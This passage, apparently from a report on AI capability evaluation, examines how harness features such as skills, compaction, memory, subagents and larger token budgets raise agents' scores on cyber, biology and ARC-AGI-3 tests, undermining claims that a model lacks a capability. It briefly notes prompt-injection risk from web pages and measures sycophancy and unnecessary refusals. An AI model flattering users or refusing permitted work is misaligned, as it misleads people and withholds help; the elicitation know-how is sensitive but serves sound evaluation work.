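Stronger models can also supply the expertise. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) had a strong model attempt a set of tasks and turned its verified runs into skills. With these skills, three weaker models scored 4.5 to 18.8 points higher on the same tasks, mainly on those the strong model had solved. The researchers work for Zep AI, which sells the service they tested, and their main benchmarks did not cover new tasks. Still, the result suggests that releasing a stronger model could weaken a claim that an older,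 unchanged model cannot do something.

In *SkillsBench*, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the instructions prescribed a needlessly heavy method. The longest and most comprehensive skills raised scores by only 0.7 points on average. Small changes in the harness may also affect whether an agent finds the right skill. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic raised the limit on skill descriptions in Claude Code from 250 to 1,536 characters.

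### Control of a screen, mouse and keyboard

An agent can operate a computer through its screen. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. The harness then carries out the action and takes another screenshot. This lets the agent use almost any program a person can use, including specialised software with no other interface. Adding screen control can therefore undermine an earlier finding that a model had no means of operating such software.

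Code is sometimes a poor substitute for using a program's graphical interface. In *CADWorld*, agents that worked from the command line often failed tasks because they built the design with a script and left a file that an engineer could not keep editing.

On other tasks, the command line can do better if the agent has the right instructions. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of agent the same 440 desktop tasks. The best screen-only agent passed 59.1%, and the best command-line agent passed 48.2% with its original skills. Expanding the skills raised command-line success to 69.3%. The researchers used the benchmark's own graders to guide the expansion, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks might be smaller. But anyone who tested only the original command-line agent would have underestimated what these models could do by at least 10.9 percentage points.

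The value of screen control also depends on the agent's other tools. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 code, screen control and access to the accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons and text fields that programs provide for screen readers. They then removed one component at a time. The OSWorld score fell by 2.8 points without the accessibility tree. It did not fall when they removed screenshots and mouse control, but the agent needed about 12% more steps.

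The agent also had a skill that explained how to use the interface, which added 1.6 points and cut the share of malformed requests from 17.4% to 1.4%. These results show that gains from separate tools overlap, so an evaluator can't predict the effect of a future product by adding up the gains from each feature.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It combined a visual browser, a terminal and connectors, and could research a question across many sources. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports dangerous-capability tests of the product and compares many of the results with those of o3, an earlier model.

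| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology laboratory problems | No better than earlier models |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Highest score of the models tested, but below the median expert |
| 10 very hard biology questions that depend on literature search | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| More than 100 capture-the-flag exercises | Similar to o3 |
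| Simulated attacks on a network | Like o3, failed without partial solution code |
| Software engineering and AI research tasks | No improvement |

ChatGPT agent was a newly trained model in the same family as o3, so comparing it with o3 does not isolate the effect of the tools. OpenAI would have had to run o3 with the full set of new tools to do that, though it did give o3 browsing in some of the biology tests.

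The pattern is still consistent with better browsing. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that the agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that needed little research, and better than o3 on tasks that required combining several sources. The result on the ten hard questions probably exaggerates the difference between the two, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

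The cybersecurity tests were unlikely to show an effect of the new terminal, because OpenAI had already given every model a Linux system with common hacking tools and a harness for running commands. It used results without browsing to keep the models from looking up solutions. Since OpenAI supplied tools that the o3 product lacked, its earlier cybersecurity finding depended less on that product.

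An agent that can browse may find a test's answers online and score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. After removing more of this contamination, OpenAI reported a lower score for o3 on the protocol questions than it had published before. But looking things up can also be part of the danger, because an agent that can assemble a method from obscure papers could do the same for an attacker.

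The product also changed while SecureBio was testing it. During two of the biology tests, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. If SecureBio had not noticed, it might have reported a temporary fault in the product as a limit of the model.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together put a model over it. It therefore applied the stronger safeguards instead of relying on a claim that the agent lacked the capability.

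OpenAI described its capability results as a lower bound that different scaffolding or longer runs might exceed. It launched the agent with memory off and tight limits on the terminal's network access, to protect users from malicious instructions hidden in web pages. OpenAI wrote of both restrictions in the system card, "We may revisit this in the future."

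## Longer context, memory and subagents

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory, a feature that carries notes from one session into the next. Memory, longer context and subagents let a model keep working on tasks that are too long or too broad for one context window, though they do not give it any new kind of action. If an evaluation found that a model failed because it lost track of its work or ran out of context, that finding may no longer hold after the developer adds these features.

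### Context windows and compaction

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so at each step the harness resends the task along with the earlier commands and their output. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, a 200,000-token context window fills up in 40 steps. The harness also determines how much of the model's maximum window the agent uses. For instance, Claude Code at first compacted Opus 4.7's conversations long before the window was full.

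In compaction, the harness usually asks the model to summarise the work so far, then replaces the earlier turns with the summary. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a harness that did this whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models.

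During compaction, the model has to guess which details will matter later. An agent repairing an online shop might record which files it changed but leave out the user's instruction not to touch the tax rates. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that an instruction given only in conversation can disappear after compaction, whereas Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk. If one evaluator puts the rules of a test in that file and another types them as the first message, they will be testing slightly different agents on any task long enough to trigger compaction.

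Small losses matter because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 200-step task with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.5% per step, the figure is 37%. This calculation assumes that every step is necessary, errors are independent and the agent never repairs one. Real agents repair some errors, and an agent that caught and fixed half of them would go from 13% to 37% with the same model. A harness feature that makes little difference on short tasks can therefore almost triple the success rate on long ones.

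In this example, compaction lets an agent work for longer but can lose facts it needs. At 5,000 tokens a step, an agent without compaction would have to stop at step 40. With four compactions it could reach step 200, but if each had a 5% chance of dropping an essential fact, about 19% of attempts would lose at least one.

OpenAI has trained a model specifically to work in this way. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. In internal tests, the model worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours. OpenAI compared it with the model it replaced in Codex:

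| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex, high effort | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, extra high effort |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) | 73.7% | 77.9% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | 66.3% | 79.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 52.8% | 58.1% |

The table cannot show how much compaction contributed, because OpenAI also changed the weights and the effort level. At medium effort, the new model beat the old one on SWE-bench Verified with 30% fewer thinking tokens, so training probably accounts for a good part of the gain on that test. A model without such training may write poorer summaries and so benefit less if a developer later adds compaction to its harness.

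### Larger token budgets

Compaction lets an evaluator give an agent a token budget many times larger than its context window. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern on its own tasks.

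With the same type of harness, newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI concluded that the ability to use a large token budget depends on the model, though it could not measure how much the harness contributed. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so many individual attackers could afford one.

AISI reports some results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, one recent model had a horizon on cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

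The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows almost in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

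In a separate study of attacks on simulated networks, AISI found that letting the agent use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, and that this required no particular technical skill from the person running it. A better model made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in one attack, while Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8.

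Outside cybersecurity, the results are more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five other benchmarks, with larger budgets than evaluators typically use. Their harness also let the models submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
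| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the coding tests were small partly because their usual budgets are already generous. AISI reports an increase of about 25% on the same two tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, performance levelled off within the very small usual budget.

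### Many attempts, and knowing which one worked

A larger budget also lets an agent start again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 40 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.87.

In practice, attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. If a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of a test's tasks and never on the rest, its average is still 5%, but 40 attempts at each task would solve only 49% of the tasks.

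The figure of 0.87 also counts cases where nobody notices the correct answer. A person who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and picks one of the 40 at random has only a 5% chance of getting a right one. Even if a checker accepts every correct answer and just 5% of the wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is correct only about half the time.

Repeated attempts probably add more to the risk in cybersecurity than in biology, because someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, while a novice with a laboratory protocol may have no cheap or safe way to check it. AISI's results are consistent with this, since extra tokens helped most where agents could test their own work and recover from mistakes.

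McFadyen and colleagues measured how much feedback helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the second figure overstates the gain, because the researchers gave a run credit if any of its answers was right. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

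The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench, but added only 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On the coding and mathematics tests, it helped only near the largest budgets, because each short attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. An evaluator who wants a model's best score may therefore have to try both methods.

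A developer can build a checker into the product. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a separate grader that compares the agent's work with the user's list of requirements and sends the work back with corrections. The grader has its own context, so the agent's reasoning does not influence it. Anthropic found that this raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The user still has to know what a good result looks like to write the requirements.

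### Memory between sessions

Compaction preserves information within one task, while memory lets an agent start a new session with lessons from earlier ones.

OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), a technical note in the Codex source code, describes how Codex builds memories in two phases. When a user opens a new session, Codex looks in the background for recent sessions that have been idle for a while. A model reads each one and writes a detailed memory and a short summary, from which Codex removes secrets such as passwords. In the second phase, Codex merges the results into a folder of files, favouring the memories that later sessions have used most and leaving out those unused for a long time. A subagent without network access then updates the folder.

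Later sessions load a summary file and can look up details as needed. According to the subagent's instructions, reposted online as *Memory Writing Agent*, the system is meant to help future agents solve similar tasks with fewer tool calls and avoid known causes of failure. The feature was off by default, according to OpenAI's user guide *Memories*, which has the same name as the technical note.

In Claude Code, memory is on by default, and the model writes the notes itself while it works. They cover the user's preferences and corrections, the state of current projects, and where to find information elsewhere. Each session loads the first 200 lines of an index, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is shorter, and the model opens the longer notes when they seem relevant. Anthropic designed the system to skip anything the model can work out from the code, including bug fixes, so it probably stores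 less technical knowledge than the Codex system does.

In May 2026 Anthropic added a process called "dreaming" to Managed Agents, its service for companies that build their own agents. Dreaming reviews past sessions on a schedule, looks for recurring mistakes and methods that worked, and reorganises stored memories. It can combine lessons from several agents, so one agent can learn from another's mistakes.

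An agent with memory can change without any update from the developer. Suppose a user has spent three months trying to get an agent to operate obscure industrial software. The agent's stored notes might include which commands crash the program, which manual is wrong and which workaround succeeded. An evaluator who installs the same version of the agent with the same model gets none of these notes. In the notation of the first section, the notes belong to the harness *h*, so the user's *h* differs from the evaluated one even though the version number is the same.

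Standard test methods make this easy to miss. Evaluators commonly start every attempt in a fresh environment so that one attempt cannot affect the next. Codex does not run its memory process for temporary sessions, and it draws memories only from approved kinds of interactive session. An automated evaluation could therefore run thousands of sessions with the memory feature on without producing any notes.

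An agent with memory can also improve over repeated attempts. In a hypothetical example, an agent with a 5% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts succeeds at least once 40% of the time. If its notes from each failure raised the next attempt's chance by one percentage point, that figure would be 63%. A test that resets the agent after every attempt could therefore understate what a persistent user achieves.

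There is little evidence on the size of the effect. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold when the legal software company Harvey tested agents with dreaming. Harvey ran this test itself, and since no completion rate can exceed 100%, the agents must have completed less than 17% of the tasks before. The notes held workarounds for particular file types and tools. Such notes might also fix some of the operational problems seen in the expert exercise with Mythos 5.2, without a new release.

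The experiments with skills in the previous section offer indirect evidence about memory. The skills that Chalef and colleagues drew from a strong model's successful runs resemble memories, and they helped weaker models. In *SkillsBench*, the instructions that models wrote for themselves before starting lowered their scores. Memories may work better than those instructions because the agent writes them after seeing what happened, but it may also draw the wrong lesson. If a command failed because a server was briefly down, the agent could note that the command does not work and then avoid it in later sessions, when it would have succeeded.

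Correct notes can also go out of date. A note about how to start a test server becomes harmful when a programmer changes the procedure. Claude Code stamps memory files with the date of the last change so that the model can judge how current they are, but it keeps the files until the user or the model deletes them. If the index grows past its limit, new sessions do not load the part beyond the limit. Neither company's documentation gives figures for how often stale notes cause failures, so an agent with a long history could perform better or worse than the one tested.

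An evaluator could let the agent practise on related tasks before the test and keep its notes. The notes would have to exclude solutions to the test, and the evaluator would need to decide how many weeks of use the practice should represent.

### Subagents

A long task can fill one agent's context with material it needs only briefly. A lead agent can instead give parts of the task to subagents, which each start with an empty context and usually send back only a summary of their results. If ten subagents each read 100,000 tokens of documents and send back 1,000, the lead agent receives 10,000 tokens instead of a million.

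Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a product whose lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, in case the conversation grows past 200,000 tokens. The lead agent starts three to five subagents at a time, reads their findings and decides whether to start more. When it has enough information, another agent adds the citations.

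In an internal Anthropic test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the system divided up the companies and found the answers. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Anthropic had built the system for questions like this, which can be split into many separate searches.

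Early versions failed in ways that a single agent cannot. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question, or kept searching for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent instructed subagents only to research "the semiconductor shortage", one researched the car industry's 2021 shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic fixed many of these problems by changing the prompts. It advised against using multiple agents for tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another, which at the time included most programming.

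In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four team designs. In the first, the agents worked separately and the harness joined their results. In the other three, the agents had a central coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or both. Every design had the same tools, prompts and limit on total iterations. The table shows each team design's average change relative to a single agent, from worst to best.

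| Type of task | Change with several agents |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could look into regulatory filings and company news at the same time. The planning tasks could not be divided this way. One of them needed only three actions: look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, and used up its budget on messages between them. The results for software repair and command-line work come from only 20 tasks each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

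Without a coordinator, one agent's mistake could go straight into the final answer. By a measure that Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs, separate agents multiplied errors by 17.2, and agents with a coordinator by 4.4. But the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. The threshold is rough, since their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, and all the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. It is still relevant to inability claims, because these concern tasks on which a single agent does badly, where teams had the most room to improve results.

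### How much of the gain comes from structure

A team of agents almost always uses more tokens than one agent, and more tokens can raise the score even without teamwork. Anthropic found that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, while a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that its teams did better mainly because they could use enough tokens on a task.

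To separate the two causes, a researcher has to compare the team with a single agent that has the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, writes the gain of a team over one ordinary run as a sum:

team − one run = (team − best single-agent method at the same budget) + (best single-agent method at the same budget − one run)

The first bracketed term is the effect of coordination, and the second is the effect of extra compute. Nobody knows the best single-agent method, so researchers substitute a simple one, such as running the model several times and taking the most common answer.

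Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this to earlier results on debate, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single run was correct 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, so debate appears to add 4.5 points. But a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was correct 74.7% of the time. The extra compute raised accuracy by about 7.6 points, and the debate then lowered it by about 3.1.

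In an audit of nine published studies, *PACE* finds the same pattern more widely. Teams beat a single run in 123 comparisons that also included a stronger alternative, such as a vote. In 53 of those comparisons, the teams' advantage disappeared against the stronger alternative. Across the studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than alternatives that used repeated samples or a matched budget.

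Debate can lower accuracy because agents persuade each other of wrong answers as well as right ones. If each round corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, accuracy moves towards 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, so a group that starts above 75% gets worse.

Most of the systems in the audit used debate or something close to it, and every agent received the same question and evidence. *PACE* proves that, in such cases, messages between agents cannot add information about the answer and can only help the agents make better use of what they already have. Subagents that read different files or websites have new information to share, so the poor results for debate do not carry over directly to products like Anthropic's.

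*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) covers a wider range of designs, including one that divides the task among agents. The researchers gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts. The single agents did as well or better, unless they had enough trouble using their context. Fresh contexts should therefore help most when one agent has more material than it can handle well.

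The financial tasks showed that structure can still matter at equal budgets. But Kim and colleagues equalised iterations, and the agent teams may have used more tokens per iteration, so part of that 81% may come from compute.

A developer could test a single agent with a very large token budget before shipping subagents. This would measure much of what a team of agents would gain from using more tokens, but it would be less informative about work that divides into many independent pieces, such as searching hundreds of files for security flaws. Claude Code can direct hundreds of subagents at a job like that, and a hundred of them with a million tokens each would use twice the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attempt.

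## How much scores rise when the harness changes and the model does not

The gains from separate tools and features overlap, so researchers have to hold the model fixed and replace the whole harness to measure the total effect. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, with a standard harness and 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which went from 49.8% to 97.5%.

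### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions, so they have to work out the controls and the goal by taking actions and seeing the results, and then plan a solution. The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, so a model loses points for taking too many actions as well as for failing a level. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, describes the baseline in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

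The most complete data are for the September version of GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize tested it with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, on games outside the public set.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Gain (points) | Cost, standard | Cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
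| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Some individual scores look erratic. With the standard harness, for example, the model scored lower at low effort than at none. But chance is very unlikely to explain gains of at least 35 points at all six effort levels.

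An evaluator who only raised the model's reasoning effort would have measured a score of at most 62.7%. With the adapted harness and no reasoning effort, the same model scored 34 points higher. All six scores with the adapted harness were within about three points of each other, so effort made little difference once the harness had changed.

The adapted harness cost less at every effort level, so its gain, unlike much of the gain from teams of agents, did not come from a larger budget. ARC Prize also compared 167 combinations of game and effort level, including public games, that Astra solved with both harnesses, and the adapted harness used 49% fewer tokens.

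How the model compares with people also depends on the harness. At maximum effort with the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human efficiency on this test. The standard score of 62.7% would not have supported that conclusion.

### What the adapted harness changed

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two harnesses by what the model can carry from one move to the next. With the standard harness, the model carries notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

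OpenAI had argued for these changes in July, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the test. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages whenever the conversation passed 175,000 characters. If the model discovered early on that a certain tile opened a door, it could later lose both its reasoning and the record of the move that revealed this.

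When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with reasoning retained and compaction switched on, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. If 48% had been a capability threshold, the safety margin would have shrunk from 34.7 to 9.7 points with no change to the weights.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and its result does not separate the effects of the two settings. But ARC Prize later made the same two kinds of change with GPT-6 Astra and measured a larger gain, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible.

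The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its simpler harness to OpenAI by saying that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. These reasons are sensible for ranking models, but a claim that a model can't do something has to hold for the best harness an attacker can get. OpenAI already used both of the excluded settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the standard score was a poor guide to what the model could do for an ordinary customer.

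This also limits what the ARC-AGI-3 results show about product updates. The low score came from a test harness that lacked two features OpenAI's product already had, so the higher score did not reflect a product update. A developer that runs its dangerous-capability tests in its own up-to-date harness would probably have both features on from the start, and would not see a 30-point jump from adding them a few months later. An outside evaluator with a generic harness is more likely to leave them out. OpenAI says it has traced low scores on another public benchmark to a harness that dropped the model's reasoning. A real update could raise scores in a similar way if it brought such a feature to a product for the first time.

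ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, but its *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model without naming the harness, so readers can still confuse the two. *Results* gives GPT-5.6 7.78% in July and GPT-6 99.95% in September, an apparent rise of 92 points in under two months. The July score matches the result from the standard harness, and the September score matches the result from the adapted one. With the standard harness both times, the rise was about 55 points, so the change of harness added about 37 points.

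Those 55 points are also evidence against the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the public games, where it had scored higher than on the others. GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% with the same two features. Reaching that score took both the stronger model and the better harness.

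### Harnesses that outsiders build

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from a group that had helped ARC Prize look for weaknesses in the test. PRO-LONG gave the model a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way. It then wrote programs to handle combat, predict the patrols' movements, and check its predictions against what happened.

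By the end of such a game, the model is using software that did not exist when the test began. ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them directly with the results of its human testers, who had no code interpreter.

The winners of ARC Prize's 2026 competition have published their solutions as open source, and anyone can run them offline. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's paper track by giving a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and letting it search that history with code. Each publication adds to *H*(*T*), the set of harnesses an attacker can obtain.

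Strands Agents, which has a toolkit to promote, reports another very large gain. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's score in the group's own open-source harness with the model's 30.16% on ARC Prize's list, a difference of almost 70 points. The two scores may come from different sets of games, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that the public games are easier. The comparison is therefore too uncertain to estimate the harness's effect, but it is further evidence that 30.16% was far below what the model could achieve.

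### METR's experiments on GPT-4 agents

In March 2024, METR published an attempt to measure how far a model's capabilities might rise after an evaluation if the developer, or someone who had stolen the weights, did further work on the agent.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups and used none of them to develop its agents. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what it thought an efficient solution would need. Success rates levelled off before the agents reached that limit, so a larger budget would probably have added little. The agents came in four versions:

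- The basic version had a short prompt and could run shell commands and Python programs.
- The chat version used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool requests.
- The next version added browsing, vision, file editing and tools for structured reasoning, along with better prompts.
- The last version generated eight possible actions at every step and chose one with a reward model, a second network trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

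METR first kept the basic harness and changed the model. GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR puts this gain at 26 points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most advanced agent.

METR kept the June version of GPT-4 and changed the harness. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of 6 points, so if the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. The new harness also used a reward model, a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4 that roughly doubled the number of tokens used per step, so the change was not purely one of software.

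Only the second comparison is relevant to product updates that don't change the model's weights. The 26 points came from post-training, in which a developer changes the weights by training a model further after it has learned to predict text. They would be relevant when a company updates a model without changing its name, as OpenAI warned developers it would do with GPT-5-Codex.

METR put considerable effort into the harness and gained 8 points. It tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's capability dramatically once the developer has trained the model competently for this kind of work. METR noted that the figure might be too low because it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service and left out some obvious techniques.

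The much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with METR's conclusion, because restoring something essential to a harness can add far more than refining one that already works. METR's simplest agent could already run commands and programs, while the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded reasoning that the model needed for its next move. GPT-4 may also have been too weak to make good use of the extra tools.

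A new harness can also lower the score. METR ran the same GPT-4 model in AutoGPT and in a LangChain agent, two open-source harnesses of the time, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic harness. The LangChain agent did worse even though METR had added its own code for handling long outputs, without which the agent performed very poorly.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 8 points is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the next 8 points are. One solution is to convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement with the old harness.

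Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation *K*₀ scores *s* with the new harness. Let *K*₁ be the amount of training computation at which a model scores *s* with the old harness. The compute-equivalent gain is *K*₁ / *K*₀.

Suppose a test score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, and a better harness lifts a model's score from 40 to 46. The compute-equivalent gain is 10^(6/10), or about 4, meaning the new harness raises the score as much as training the model with about four times the computation would. If a tenfold increase raised the score by 20 points instead, the same 6-point gain would be equivalent to only 10^(6/20), or about 2, times the computation.

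The measure puts product updates and new models on the same scale. A company that would always run a dangerous-capability test after training a model with four times the computation might skip the test after a harness update that had the same effect.

To calculate the gain, however, a researcher needs several models that differ mainly in training computation, and companies seldom publish how much computation they used to train their leading models. The measure also fails for scores near the maximum. A score of 100% does not correspond to a unique value of *K*₁, so nobody could calculate the compute-equivalent gain behind GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect result.

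METR made a rougher comparison of this kind, measuring improvements in units of "GPTs". OpenAI's post-training raised scores by about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work added 8 points, about a third of that gain if scores rise evenly between the two models. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra added 7.6 points with the standard harness, while changing the harness added 29.7 points to the newer model, almost four times as much.

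### When a harness changes what the test measures

A harness can change scores partly by altering the test itself. The clearest evidence comes from tests of safe behaviour, not dangerous capability. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models from February 2026 for social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three harnesses, giving 60,112 scored answers in total. Gringras publicly registered the design in advance, which reduces the risk of choosing the analysis to fit the results.

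In the first harness, ReAct, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The second uses several agents. Each lowered the safety score by an average of 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating scores as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, splits a prompt into parts for separate workers and then combines their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one more failure in every 14 answers.

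Most of the loss may have come from how map-reduce divided the questions. Many were multiple choice, and the harness usually left out the answer options when it passed a question to the workers. The final step then had to choose among those options using answers from workers that had not seen them. In a sample of 150 prompts, 75 contained markers for answer options before the split, and at most five still had them at any one worker position afterwards.

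Gringras then asked the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, the safety score was 4.8 points higher on the bias test and 19.6 points higher on the sycophancy test. These differences also reflect a change in scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones.

In a separate comparison, three worker agents each received the whole question. Their combined answers scored 772 out of 1,100 on multiple-choice questions, the same as direct answers, and 837 on open questions, compared with 843 for direct answers. Dividing the work among agents therefore did little harm in this test when every agent saw the full question.

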